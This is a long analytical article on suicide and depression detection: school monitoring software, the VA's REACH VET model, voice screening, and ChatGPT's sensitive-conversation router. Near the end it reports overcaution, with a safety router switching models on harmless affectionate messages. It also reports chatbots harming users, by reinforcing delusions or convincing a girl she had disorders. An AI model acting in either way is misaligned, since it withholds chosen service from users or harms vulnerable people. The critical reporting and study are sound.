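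Figures from Vancouver, a district in Washington state, allow a rough guess at how many pupils such software misses. Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle issued alerts of some kind about nearly 2,200 pupils there, or about 10% of enrolment, which was therefore about 22,000. In a national survey from 2019, 18.8% of high-school students reported having seriously considered attempting suicide. If a third of Vancouver's pupils were of high-school age, that rate would imply nearly 1,400 such pupils. Gaggle flagged a little over 1,000 documents for suicide, but this number includes false alarms, younger pupils and presumably several documents by the same person. The software probably missed a large share of the pupils who had thought about suicide, perhaps most of them, because they never wrote about it on a school account.

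### Seventy-two involuntary examinations

In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, officers told public school-board meetings that the district's safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. According to Lurye, these led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation, about one for every seven alerts. The cases fell under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental-health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

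The authorities compelled an evaluation 72 times, but the figure doesn't show what the evaluators concluded. The software helped to find 72 children in serious danger only if the officers were right every time, and they may have erred on the side of caution, as in the Ohio case that began with a call from Facebook. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and damaging. He gave no figures, but the possibility matters because a child taken away in error would suffer the same trauma without being protected from any danger.

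Polk's count also looks low, at about one alert a year for every 800 pupils. In Vancouver, the same company flagged one pupil in ten within a year. The Polk officers probably counted only the alerts that reached the safety programme after somebody had dismissed the rest, since pupils in Florida are unlikely to be so much less distressed. If so, one in seven is the rate among serious alerts, and the rate among all alerts would be much lower.

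### What a mistaken flag costs

Most mistaken flags end in an awkward conversation. Bryn Foster, a pupil at Vancouver's arts school, wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene, and the principal's office called her in. "I'm glad they're being safe about it," she said, "but I also think it can be a bit much." About one in four pupils at her school set off an alert, compared with one in ten across the district, possibly because arts pupils write more fiction and more about their feelings. They may also have more troubles.

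Other mistakes were harder to correct. In Lawrence, Gaggle wrongly flagged a photography class's work as nudity and automatically deleted the pictures from the pupils' school accounts. Only pupils who had kept copies on their own devices could show that it was a false alarm.

The harshest case began with an alert about violence rather than self-harm. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a school chat, after friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. Gaggle flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her parents' lawsuit says that officers strip-searched her and that she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had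 misused the product and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A child flagged under the vendor's criteria may therefore face consequences set by someone else, in this case the state legislature.

Such mistakes also happen when the police are not involved. A teacher told RAND's interviewers that the school had suspended a pupil with a mental-health problem who might have seen a counsellor instead.

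Monitoring can also change the behaviour of pupils it never flags. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, Oklahoma, is one example of the silencing that Marks feared on Facebook. After she learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. Her father had asked whether she could use her own laptop instead, but the district refused. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that pupils find a workaround once they know that the software flags them, which would mean that it gradually stops detecting the pupils with the most to hide.

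### Has the net widened?

The reach of these systems has grown. Early products collected public social-media posts from a particular area, while current ones read private emails, documents and searches. The Vancouver files included pupils' role-play sessions with AI chatbots. Smith's *‘Unapologetically loud’* reports that student journalists in Lawrence found Gaggle scanning documents that people had shared from private accounts, although the district maintained that it scanned only school accounts and devices.

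Four of the fourteen vendors, including Securly, also give each pupil a risk or wellness score. These scores come close to the lasting mental-health profiles that Marks warned against.

There is little evidence on whether the trigger criteria have widened. Lawrence bought Gaggle to help with mental health and "crisis management", yet Gaggle flagged one of its pupils, Natasha Torkzaban, for editing a document that contained the words "mental health". That criterion is broad, but it is evidence of threshold creep only if an earlier version of the software would have let the document through, and nobody outside the company can check. The only documented change to the settings was meant to reduce false alerts. Lawrence officials made it after the trouble with the photography class, but they don't appear to have released figures from before and after.

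A narrower word list can do little by itself to stop the software from outing pupils. The Vancouver screenshots potentially outed at least six pupils to school officials after they had written about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. Removing such words from the triggers would spare a pupil flagged for those words alone, but it would not have helped a pupil in Durham, North Carolina. An advocate told the school board there that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had outed the pupil to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023.

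The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against such software, describes a case in which Gaggle reported a 13-year-old transgender boy for a school assignment about his past suicide attempt and the therapy that followed. His account was true, and a history of attempts is a real sign of risk, so a clinician might well have wanted to know. But there was no current crisis. He had been trying to confide in one teacher who had asked, and he said that officials "freaked out".

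### The case for the software

Counsellors who use these systems often value them. The same Vancouver counsellor who described the workarounds called Gaggle "good for catching suicide and self-harm". The counsellor received three or four alerts a month, and in about half the cases the district contacted the parents immediately. Often the family had not known. K-12 Dive reported that school staff told RAND's researchers of instances in which the tools had worked. In Highline, near Seattle, a middle-school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately typed messages that Gaggle would pass on to staff. According to the former superintendent, this was the pupil's way of asking for help.

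In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, claiming that its Gemini chatbot, which she used on a school Chromebook, had convinced her that she had many psychological disorders and brought her close to suicide. No adult knew until the school's monitoring software sent an alert. According to *Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student’s Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026), the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school but was still on the distribution list, and who told the parents. The software may well have saved the girl's life, but only because someone who no longer had any duty to her read the message and acted on it. At another school with an outdated contact list, the alert might go to an inbox that nobody opens.

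Such stories show that the software sometimes finds a child whom adults had missed. They can't show how often, because nobody collects the opposite stories as carefully, and because some of these children would have told a friend or a parent a week later. Counsellors also make an argument that is harder to test. Chele Pierce, who works at a Vancouver high school, said that an alert lets her meet a pupil she might not have met before. She may be right, but if false alarms also count as benefits, no alert can count as evidence against the software.

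GoGuardian claims that counties using its software have 26% lower youth suicide rates. It also credits its work with ending suicides in Neosho, Missouri, where an average of two pupils a year had died by suicide before the district adopted the program and none did in the following four years. If the old average had continued, the probability of four years without a death would have been roughly 1 in 3,000, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But a district may well buy such software after an unusually bad run, which would probably have ended anyway, and may hire counsellors at the same time. The company could also choose its example from every district it serves. Counties that buy the software may differ from others in wealth or access to care, which could explain the 26% figure.

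*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a peer-reviewed test of the alerts. The researchers came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Bark, a company that monitors school accounts for free in more than 2,600 districts. They matched each of 227 pupils whose writing had set off a severe alert with five pupils at the same school who were about as active online. A severe alert meant a statement, confirmed by human reviewers, that indicated a recent or imminent suicide attempt or self-harm. The researchers compared the milder alerts that both groups had set off earlier, in eight categories such as cyberbullying, depression and profanity. Pupils with five or more kinds of earlier alert had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert as pupils with none, with a wide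 uncertainty range of 34 to 180 times.

Both measures in this strong association came from Bark's software. The study shows that pupils who set off many of Bark's milder alerts are more likely to set off its most serious one. The researchers acknowledge that they had no hospital records or other objective health outcomes. They report that severe alerts are more than 95% accurate but do not separate missed cases from false alarms, so the alerts' predictive value is unknown.

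RAND's report, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, as Bryan and Lurye noted. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of its researchers, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors. Vancouver paid $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor, who could not read 22,000 pupils' documents but could talk to many of the pupils.

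The Owasso school district's experience shows that detection helps little if the school doesn't respond well. The district received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at Owasso High School, died by suicide after relentless bullying by classmates. Federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. People had told the school directly about such problems, so a more sensitive classifier would not have been the obvious remedy.

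### The Lawrence lawsuit

In 2024 the student journalists at Lawrence High School persuaded the district to exempt them from Gaggle by arguing that it let officials see their reporting before publication. In August 2025 nine current and former students sued, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and the freedom of the press, and that the district had never honoured the exemption.

The district then asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. According to Smith, in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, it didn't mention that it had switched to ManagedMethods, which does the same kind of scanning. The district had not announced the switch, and the school board had not voted on it. O'Daffer and colleagues list ManagedMethods as having no human reviewers. They may be wrong about this, as they seem to be about Gaggle, but if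 they are right, the district removed a check on false alarms without telling pupils or their parents.

In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the change of vendor did not end the case. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that she let the First Amendment (free speech) and Fourth Amendment (unreasonable searches) claims against the district continue. She dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitored them, and removed two school administrators from the suit. Bloomberg Law reported that one of the administrators had questioned pupils about the photography assignments, which the software had flagged as child pornography, and that the students could not show his questioning was clearly unlawful.

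The students have had their clearest success over public records. They requested the contracts and internal messages about the switch to ManagedMethods, and the district made them wait for months. Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith, and in the summer of 2026 she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). That is more than two-thirds of what the district had agreed to pay for three years of Gaggle. A jury is due to hear the constitutional claims in January 2027.

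## Predicting suicide risk and screening for depression in health care

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used software in its REACH VET program to identify the patients at the highest statistical risk of suicide so that a clinician can contact them. The VA can find out what happened to the patients it flags because it runs the country's largest integrated health system and can match its patients' records to death certificates. Facebook and the school vendors could not do this for most of the people they flagged.

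### How REACH VET chooses patients

REACH VET uses health records, so it can flag a patient who has never mentioned suicide. VA researchers began with 381 variables, and Ronald Kessler, a professor of health care policy at Harvard, helped cut them to 61, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). The remaining variables include past suicide attempts, diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder, certain prescriptions and recent visits to an emergency room. Kessler used a penalized regression, which discards variables that add little, because adding too many eventually makes a model's predictions worse.

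Every month the VA scores everyone who has used its health care in the past two years. It flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each of about 140 facilities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined seven facilities for *Veteran Suicide* (2022) and found that their lists for June 2021 each had between 16 and 46 names.

A coordinator at the facility has a week to find a suitable clinician for each newly listed veteran. The clinician then has another week to check the veteran's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments, and contact the veteran. VA guidance requires the clinician to tell veterans that their statistical risk is raised and to discuss further help, which may include a written safety plan listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. The VA's director of suicide prevention told Government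 Executive that these conversations are unscripted and that clinicians ask veterans what they would find useful.

A veteran flagged in error therefore faces an unexpected and perhaps alarming conversation with a clinician. But the clinician can read the whole record and listen to the veteran, which the officers in the Ohio case could not or would not do. If the veteran describes an intention to die, a separate evaluation follows, which can lead to hospitalization.

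An official at one facility told GAO that the model had flagged newly diagnosed cancer patients because they used the hospital so heavily. The official thought the model could help these veterans most, since they were seeing plenty of doctors but nobody in mental health. Flagging them is also a clear case of medicalization under Conrad's definition, because heavy hospital use becomes a reason for a mental health conversation before anybody has noticed distress.

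### A list of fixed length

The top 0.1% cutoff is practical because it gives each facility a list short enough for its staff to work through, but it is not a clinical boundary. When VA scientists first tested their approach, patients above the cutoff died by suicide at 30 times the rate of VA patients overall, as McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) recount in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. Patients just below it were also at high risk.

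If a clinic calls everyone who scores 10 or more on a depression questionnaire, it makes more calls when patients become more distressed or when somebody lowers the cut-off to 8. REACH VET instead flags one in every thousand VA patients, however distressed they are as a group. This caps the workload and rules out threshold creep through a lowered score, but it doesn't guarantee that the people flagged are seriously ill. If VA patients became much healthier, the program would still flag the same proportion of them, and those cases would be milder.

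The ranking is also relative to other patients at the same facility, so a veteran could be on the list in one city but not in another, or could drop off because other patients got worse. This would not make sense for a diagnosis, but it is normal for a waiting list or any other way of rationing staff time.

Places on the VA's list are limited, and many have gone to the same people. GAO counted 351,234 flags for 98,814 veterans between February 2017 and June 2021. About 72% were repeats, and the model flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. Clinicians don't have to contact a veteran again after a repeat flag unless they think it necessary.

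Officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of the veterans the model identified. Yet about 76% of those veterans had not previously had a "high-risk flag", a warning VA staff add to a patient's record. A veteran may see a psychiatrist regularly without having a flag. Unpublished VA evaluations suggested that the model mostly finds people who already get the department's most intensive mental health care. The VA has proposed a pilot that would focus on high-risk patients who seem to be drifting away from treatment, which looks like a better use of a short list.

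A longer list would include more people at risk, but some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams already make it hard to follow up with veterans who don't respond.

### Fewer recorded attempts, no measurable effect on deaths

Patients tend to reach the top of the list when they are at their worst, so many would improve even if nobody called them. McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this by running the algorithm on old records. They found 36,604 patients it would have flagged between March 2014 and December 2015, before the program existed, and compared them with 40,816 patients it flagged between March 2017 and December 2018. For each group, they measured the change from the six months before the flag to the six months after.

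Care across the VA might also have changed between the two periods, so the researchers looked at patients just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%, whom the program did not contact in either period. This design is called "triple differences" because it compares before with after, flagged patients with those just below the cut-off, and the program years with the earlier ones.

Once the program was running, the share of flagged patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by about 10 percentage points after the flag, compared with 4 points for patients just below the threshold, a gap of 6 points. In the earlier period, the corresponding falls were 7 and 3 points, a gap of 4. The program's estimated effect is the difference between these gaps, about 2 points. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, their estimate rose to 5 points. Adjusting for only two variables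 rarely more than doubles an effect, so the direction of this finding is easier to trust than its size.

Flagged patients also completed slightly more outpatient appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among those without a recent safety plan, the chance of getting one rose by about 8 percentage points. But the researchers found no effect on suicide. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients had died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 92 of 36,602 in the earlier period (0.25%).

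In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed more patients for up to two years and again found no association between the program and suicide or death from any cause. They estimated that suicide risk over two years was 8% lower with the program, but the data were compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. The program may therefore save some lives, but nobody has shown that it does. They would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year, but had roughly 250,000. They suggest that the program may work less well for men and for people who use more lethal methods, because those who die by suicide differ from those who survive an attempt.

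Officials have sometimes claimed more than this. David Shulkin, who introduced the program and later became VA secretary, told Government Executive that research had shown it was "saving veterans lives". The department's chief technology officer told Congress only that it improved outpatient care and reduced suicide attempts, which the 2021 evaluation supports.

The evaluators worked for the VA, and McCarthy had helped build the original model, but they twice published a disappointing result about deaths. Facebook published no outcomes. The VA and Facebook differed less on consent than Marks suggested, because the VA classified the 2021 evaluation as part of its operations rather than as research, and so needed neither approval from an institutional review board nor the patients' consent.

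### The 2025 revision

In March 2024 Disabled American Veterans, a charity, complained that the VA's suicide risk model used male veterans as its baseline, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). An investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation that covers women, found that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but had no equivalent for any group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both linked to suicide among women veterans. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that one in three women veterans and one in 50 men tell a VA clinician that they have experienced military sexual trauma.

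Giving men extra weight may have been statistically correct, since men die by suicide more often. The omissions are harder to defend, because the model could not account for experiences that none of its variables recorded.

The VA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, according to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. The new version includes both kinds of trauma and drops race and ethnicity. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, it uses 650 predictors, including data on the area where a patient lives, and its developers built it on the records of more than 7 million veterans. In its summary, the laboratory claims that the model identifies cases better and performs fairly across demographic groups, but gives no figures for either claim.

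Adding new kinds of harm to a symptom checklist would normally widen it, much as the definition of bullying widened. But if the number of people flagged is fixed, the same addition changes only who is flagged. A woman flagged because of sexual trauma displaces someone else, perhaps a divorced man whose risk is no lower than before.

The laboratory also describes the flagged group as at high risk of "suicide and other serious health events", which sounds broader than suicide alone. This wording isn't good evidence that the target has drifted, because GAO had already described the model in similar terms in 2022.

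### From the 2019 review to newer models

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher and colleagues in *JAMA Psychiatry*, covered 64 models from 17 studies. The models were good at finding groups with unusually high rates of suicide, but with most models, fewer than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. SMI Adviser, a US service for clinicians, concluded that such models are not useful on their own. According to HCPLive's *Suicide prediction models show significant innaccuracy*, Belsher and colleagues recommended deciding what predictive value would be acceptable before testing any new model.

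REACH VET does no better on this measure. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recalculated the original model's scores for five months of 2018. On average, it flagged 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients each month, and between three and four of those flagged died by suicide within 30 days. That is a positive predictive value of 0.054%, or about one in 1,850. The model did not flag 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide in that period.

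If the target is either a suicide attempt or a suicide, the same list's predictive value is about a hundred times higher, at 5.2%, and the share of cases missed falls to 85.5%. The predictive value also depends on the length of follow-up. In the 2021 evaluation, 0.28% of flagged patients had died by suicide within six months.

The predictive value was low partly because suicide is rare. About 179 VA patients died by suicide in an average month, so even a perfect model that put all of them on a list of 6,276 would have a predictive value of only 2.8%. The 98.1% of suicides that the model missed is more worrying, because a perfect model would have missed none. Harris and colleagues note that the program was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some of the deaths it predicted, though they think this effect was small.

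A longer list misses far fewer people. Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested models on outpatient visits in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*. The highest-scoring 5% of visits to mental health specialists accounted for 48% of later suicides and 43% of later attempts. Within 90 days, 5.4% of the high-scoring patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by it. These patients were already in specialist care, where suicide is more common, so the figures can't be applied to the whole VA. A clinic that flagged 5% of its patients instead of 0.1% would also have fifty times as many people to call.

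More complex software has not solved the problem so far. *Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers* followed 800,579 soldiers after they left active service, of whom 2,084 died by suicide. A fairly simple model distinguished those at risk about as well as a complex combination of machine-learning methods, except over the shortest periods. *Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (2026) compared machine learning with the PHQ-2, a two-question depression questionnaire. The machine-learning models predicted suicidal thoughts only modestly better, and most of the veterans they flagged did not have such thoughts.

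Focusing on veterans who have recently been in hospital may help more. Kessler told Government Executive that if the VA applied another model to this group, it could reach three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same money and effort. The research was still in progress, but the reasoning is sound because the suicide rate is much higher in this group.

Even a very low predictive value may be enough to justify a phone call. *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* calculates how accurate a model must be for a given intervention to be worth its cost. The VA's calls may well be worth their cost, given the better attendance and fewer admissions, even if almost none of the people called would have died by suicide.

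### Screening by voice, and the questionnaire behind it

The VA also plans to analyse the sound and wording of calls to its crisis line for signs of imminent suicide risk, Kristen Smith (2026) reported in *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory*. Companies have built similar software that screens for depression using recorded speech, written text or phone data such as movement and sleep.

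Developers usually train such software on recordings of a large number of people speaking. The same people fill in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often they have had each of nine problems, such as low mood or poor sleep, in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive result. The model learns which features of a voice go with a positive or negative result.

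The PHQ-9 is only a screening test. In 2019, Levis, Benedetti and Thombs pooled data from many studies to compare its results with diagnostic interviews. At a cut-off of 10, it had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%. A voice model trained on PHQ-9 scores learns to reproduce the test's false positives, just as Facebook's classifier learned to repeat its reviewers' mistakes.

Kintsugi Voice, an American product, has one of the larger published validations. Mazur and colleagues (2025) collected at least 25 seconds of speech from each of 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada. In identifying people with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, the software had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%. This is well above chance, and impressive for 25 seconds of speech on no particular topic. But the volunteers came through social media and may differ from patients in a waiting room.

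The two sets of errors add up. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would be diagnosed with major depression in an interview. The PHQ-9 would flag 88 of them, along with 135 of the other 900. If the voice software agreed with the questionnaire as often as it did in the study, and its errors were otherwise random, the results would look like this:

| | PHQ-9 | Voice software |
|---|---|---|
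| Patients flagged | 223 | about 365 |
| Flagged patients with major depression | 88 | about 66 |
| Positive predictive value | 39% | 18% |

The software would flag more people than the PHQ-9 questionnaire but find fewer who are depressed. It would also flag about 96 of the 135 people whom the questionnaire had wrongly flagged, and all 96 would count as successes in a validation against the PHQ-9. The software's main advantage is that it could reach people who never fill in a questionnaire, but a clinic that can give patients the PHQ-9 would do better to use that instead.

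Testing large language models that propose diagnoses from written case descriptions raises a related problem, because somebody has to decide which answers are right. Three weeks after his wife's death, a man might feel low, sleep badly, eat little, have no energy and be unable to concentrate. Many people would call this grief, but he has the five symptoms that the DSM requires for major depression, and the manual no longer excludes recently bereaved people. A model that diagnoses him with major depression might be overdiagnosing him, or it might simply be applying the manual, in which case any fault would lie with the panel that changed the rule. A fair test needs many such cases of ordinary distress, because a model that diagnosed everybody would get full marks on a test that included only patients with disorders.

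### Should doctors screen everyone?

In 2023 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of outside experts whose advice shapes American primary care, recommended that doctors screen all adults for depression, but judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening them for suicide risk. It had reached the same conclusions about adolescents aged 12 to 18 a year earlier. Canada's equivalent panel, however, recommended against routine depression screening for adults in 2013, and the UK National Screening Committee has also advised against a national programme.

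The American panel relied on a review by O'Connor and colleagues (2023) that pooled eight trials with 10,244 participants. The odds of being depressed six to twelve months later were about 40% lower in the groups that received screening programmes. However, many of those programmes also included other measures, such as extra support for patients or training for staff.

This is the main objection of Brett Thombs, a co-author of the PHQ-9 analysis and the best-known critic of routine screening. He argues that a fair trial must randomize people before screening them, exclude those already being treated for depression, and offer both groups the same care. Otherwise the benefit may come from better treatment, which a clinic could provide without screening. He also worries about overdiagnosis, because people identified by a questionnaire tend to have milder symptoms than those who seek help, and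 may benefit less from drugs while facing the same side effects.

Thombs is right that the pooled result cannot separate the effects of the questionnaire from those of the care that came with it. But the task force recommends screening together with proper diagnosis and treatment, so it does not claim that the questionnaire works by itself. The disagreement matters more for software, which often flags people but provides little further care.

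A German trial by Kohlmann and colleagues (2024) is closer to that situation. They screened people online and randomly assigned 1,178 who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 to receive no feedback, standard feedback or tailored feedback. The automated feedback told people they might be depressed and advised them where to find help. Six months later, the three groups were about equally depressed on average.

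The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has gone well beyond what the task force recommended on suicide risk. It asks its patients about suicidal thoughts every year and gives those who screen positive a fuller evaluation. The department's *VA boosts Veteran suicide risk screening, evaluations to record levels* (2026) reported that 88% of patients had completed the annual screen in the year to March 2026, and that 96% of those judged to be at risk had a full evaluation within 24 hours. These figures measure how much screening the VA does, not whether it prevents suicides. In the strategy's favour, an earlier study found that it identified veterans who were not receiving mental health treatment, according to Healio's *VA strategy may effectively identify veterans at risk for suicide* (2020).

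Direct questions also miss many people. McCarthy reports that VA patients who acknowledged suicidal thoughts on the ninth question of the PHQ-9 were at higher risk, but that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative. Some of these patients presumably hid their thoughts, and others may not have had any when asked. By the department's count, more than 60% of veterans who die by suicide had not been in VA care in the previous two years, so neither the questions nor REACH VET could have reached them.

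## How ChatGPT and Claude decide that a conversation is sensitive

A chatbot company has only what people type, often in the middle of a conversation about something else, while the VA has medical records to score and a yearly question to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run software that looks for signs of crisis in these conversations. In response to those signs, OpenAI has changed which model answers, while Anthropic displays a helpline banner alongside the answer.

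### One message through ChatGPT

Suppose that in the autumn of 2025 a woman types to ChatGPT, "I can't keep doing this. I just want it all to stop." She may mean that she wants to leave her job or that she wants to die. She is using GPT-4o, an older model that she chose because she finds it warmer than its successor, GPT-5.

OpenAI defines sensitive conversations in written guides that it calls taxonomies. Each guide describes one kind of sensitive conversation, along with good and bad replies to it. OpenAI says that it maps the possible harms, asks outside mental-health experts to review its definitions, trains its models accordingly and measures how often their replies comply. One taxonomy covers suicide and self-harm, another covers psychosis and mania, along with "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions", and a third covers emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI chose psychosis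 and mania because they are fairly common emergencies with intense symptoms. It says that its work on suicide already dealt with depression at its most acute.

A router then checks the message. OpenAI built this software to choose between fast models and slower reasoning models, and in September 2025 also began using it to detect signs of distress. If the router classifies the woman's message as sensitive, a different model answers it, but her next message may go back to GPT-4o.

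Whichever model answers also writes any helpline notice, so it can fit the wording to the conversation but can also leave the notice out. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, to acknowledge the person's feelings and to suggest professional help: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere. Finally, other classifiers check the reply and block it if it breaks OpenAI's rules, with stronger protections for minors and people who haven't logged in.

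Each step can fail separately. The router may misclassify a complaint about work as a crisis, or fail to detect a crisis. The model may then reply badly, which OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 is more likely in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

### What OpenAI's estimates count

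In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users. If the shares haven't changed, the first group would include at least 1.5 million people and the second at least 700,000, with some people in both.

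OpenAI's estimates do not count people whom ChatGPT has harmed, since someone who tells a chatbot about a plan to die may have had the plan for months. The Decoder, a technology news site, appears to have misread the estimate when it wrote that, by OpenAI's own account, ChatGPT negatively affects well over a million people a week.

The estimates also depend heavily on definitions. OpenAI found "explicit or implicit" indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. If it had applied this looser definition to users too, the 0.15% would have been higher without any change in anyone's state of mind. OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" as it refines its taxonomies and as its methods and its users' behaviour change. A change in the figure next year would therefore not show that more users were suicidal or that ChatGPT had become safer.

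Measurement errors could matter just as much. If the software behind the estimate wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the users who had said nothing suicidal, these errors alone would make up 0.1% of users, two-thirds of the published figure. The software would also miss people who only hint at their intentions, which would lower the estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events, but doesn't explain how it corrected for them.

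In a footnote to the estimates, OpenAI describes the same problem in detection as a trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives," it writes, comparing the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about ten in every 100,000. Suppose the software catches nine of those ten. For at least half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag at most nine of the other 99,990 messages, which means a specificity of about 99.99%. That is hard to achieve when the software has only a few lines of text from which to assess someone's state of mind.

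The footnote is right about the statistics, and it is more candid than anything Facebook or the school vendors published on the subject. But OpenAI gives neither the precision nor the recall of its detection, so readers can't tell where it settled on this trade-off. "Some false positives" could mean one or a hundred for each true case.

### What the clinicians disagreed about

OpenAI publishes one figure on how often experts agree. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious mental-health situations and judged whether each was desirable. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

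This measures how well the clinicians agreed when grading replies, not how well experts agree on who is in crisis. The conversations they reviewed already involved serious situations, so they did not have to decide whether a message like "I just want it all to stop" should trigger an intervention.

The clinicians' agreement is also weaker than it sounds, because they would often agree by chance. Two clinicians approving replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half, and 58% of the time if each approved 70%. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", which seems about right.

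OpenAI could learn where experts think detection should begin by showing clinicians a sample of ordinary messages, including some its software ignored, and asking which they would flag. It doesn't appear to have published such a test. Clinicians who disagree about roughly a quarter of replies would probably disagree about many ambiguous messages too, in which case any error rate would depend partly on whose judgment OpenAI used as the standard.

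OpenAI's headline result also focuses on replies. The company estimates that its updated model cut undesired replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. Presumably it can only grade the conversations that its software finds, so the estimate would leave out bad replies to people in crisis whom the software missed.

### The dispute over the router

OpenAI introduced its distress routing under pressure over missed crises. In late August 2025, parents sued the company after their 16-year-old son, a Californian, killed himself. The same week, according to Axios, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. OpenAI announced the routing on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), adding that it would apply "regardless of which model a person first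 selected".

On 27 September, users discovered that gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had never documented, was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day that when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

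Many paying subscribers were furious. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", and notes that users couldn't turn the feature off. The charge of secrecy is only half right, because OpenAI had announced almost four weeks earlier that it would override people's choice of model, though it didn't tell them when it was doing so.

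The most detailed evidence of needless switching comes from *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025). Lex examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, using technical data that recorded which model had answered. The router switched models after Lex wrote "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus" (Nexus is Lex's name for the chatbot). It did not switch when Lex only asked ChatGPT to distil its previous reply, but it did when Lex began the same request with "That's amazing, Nexus."

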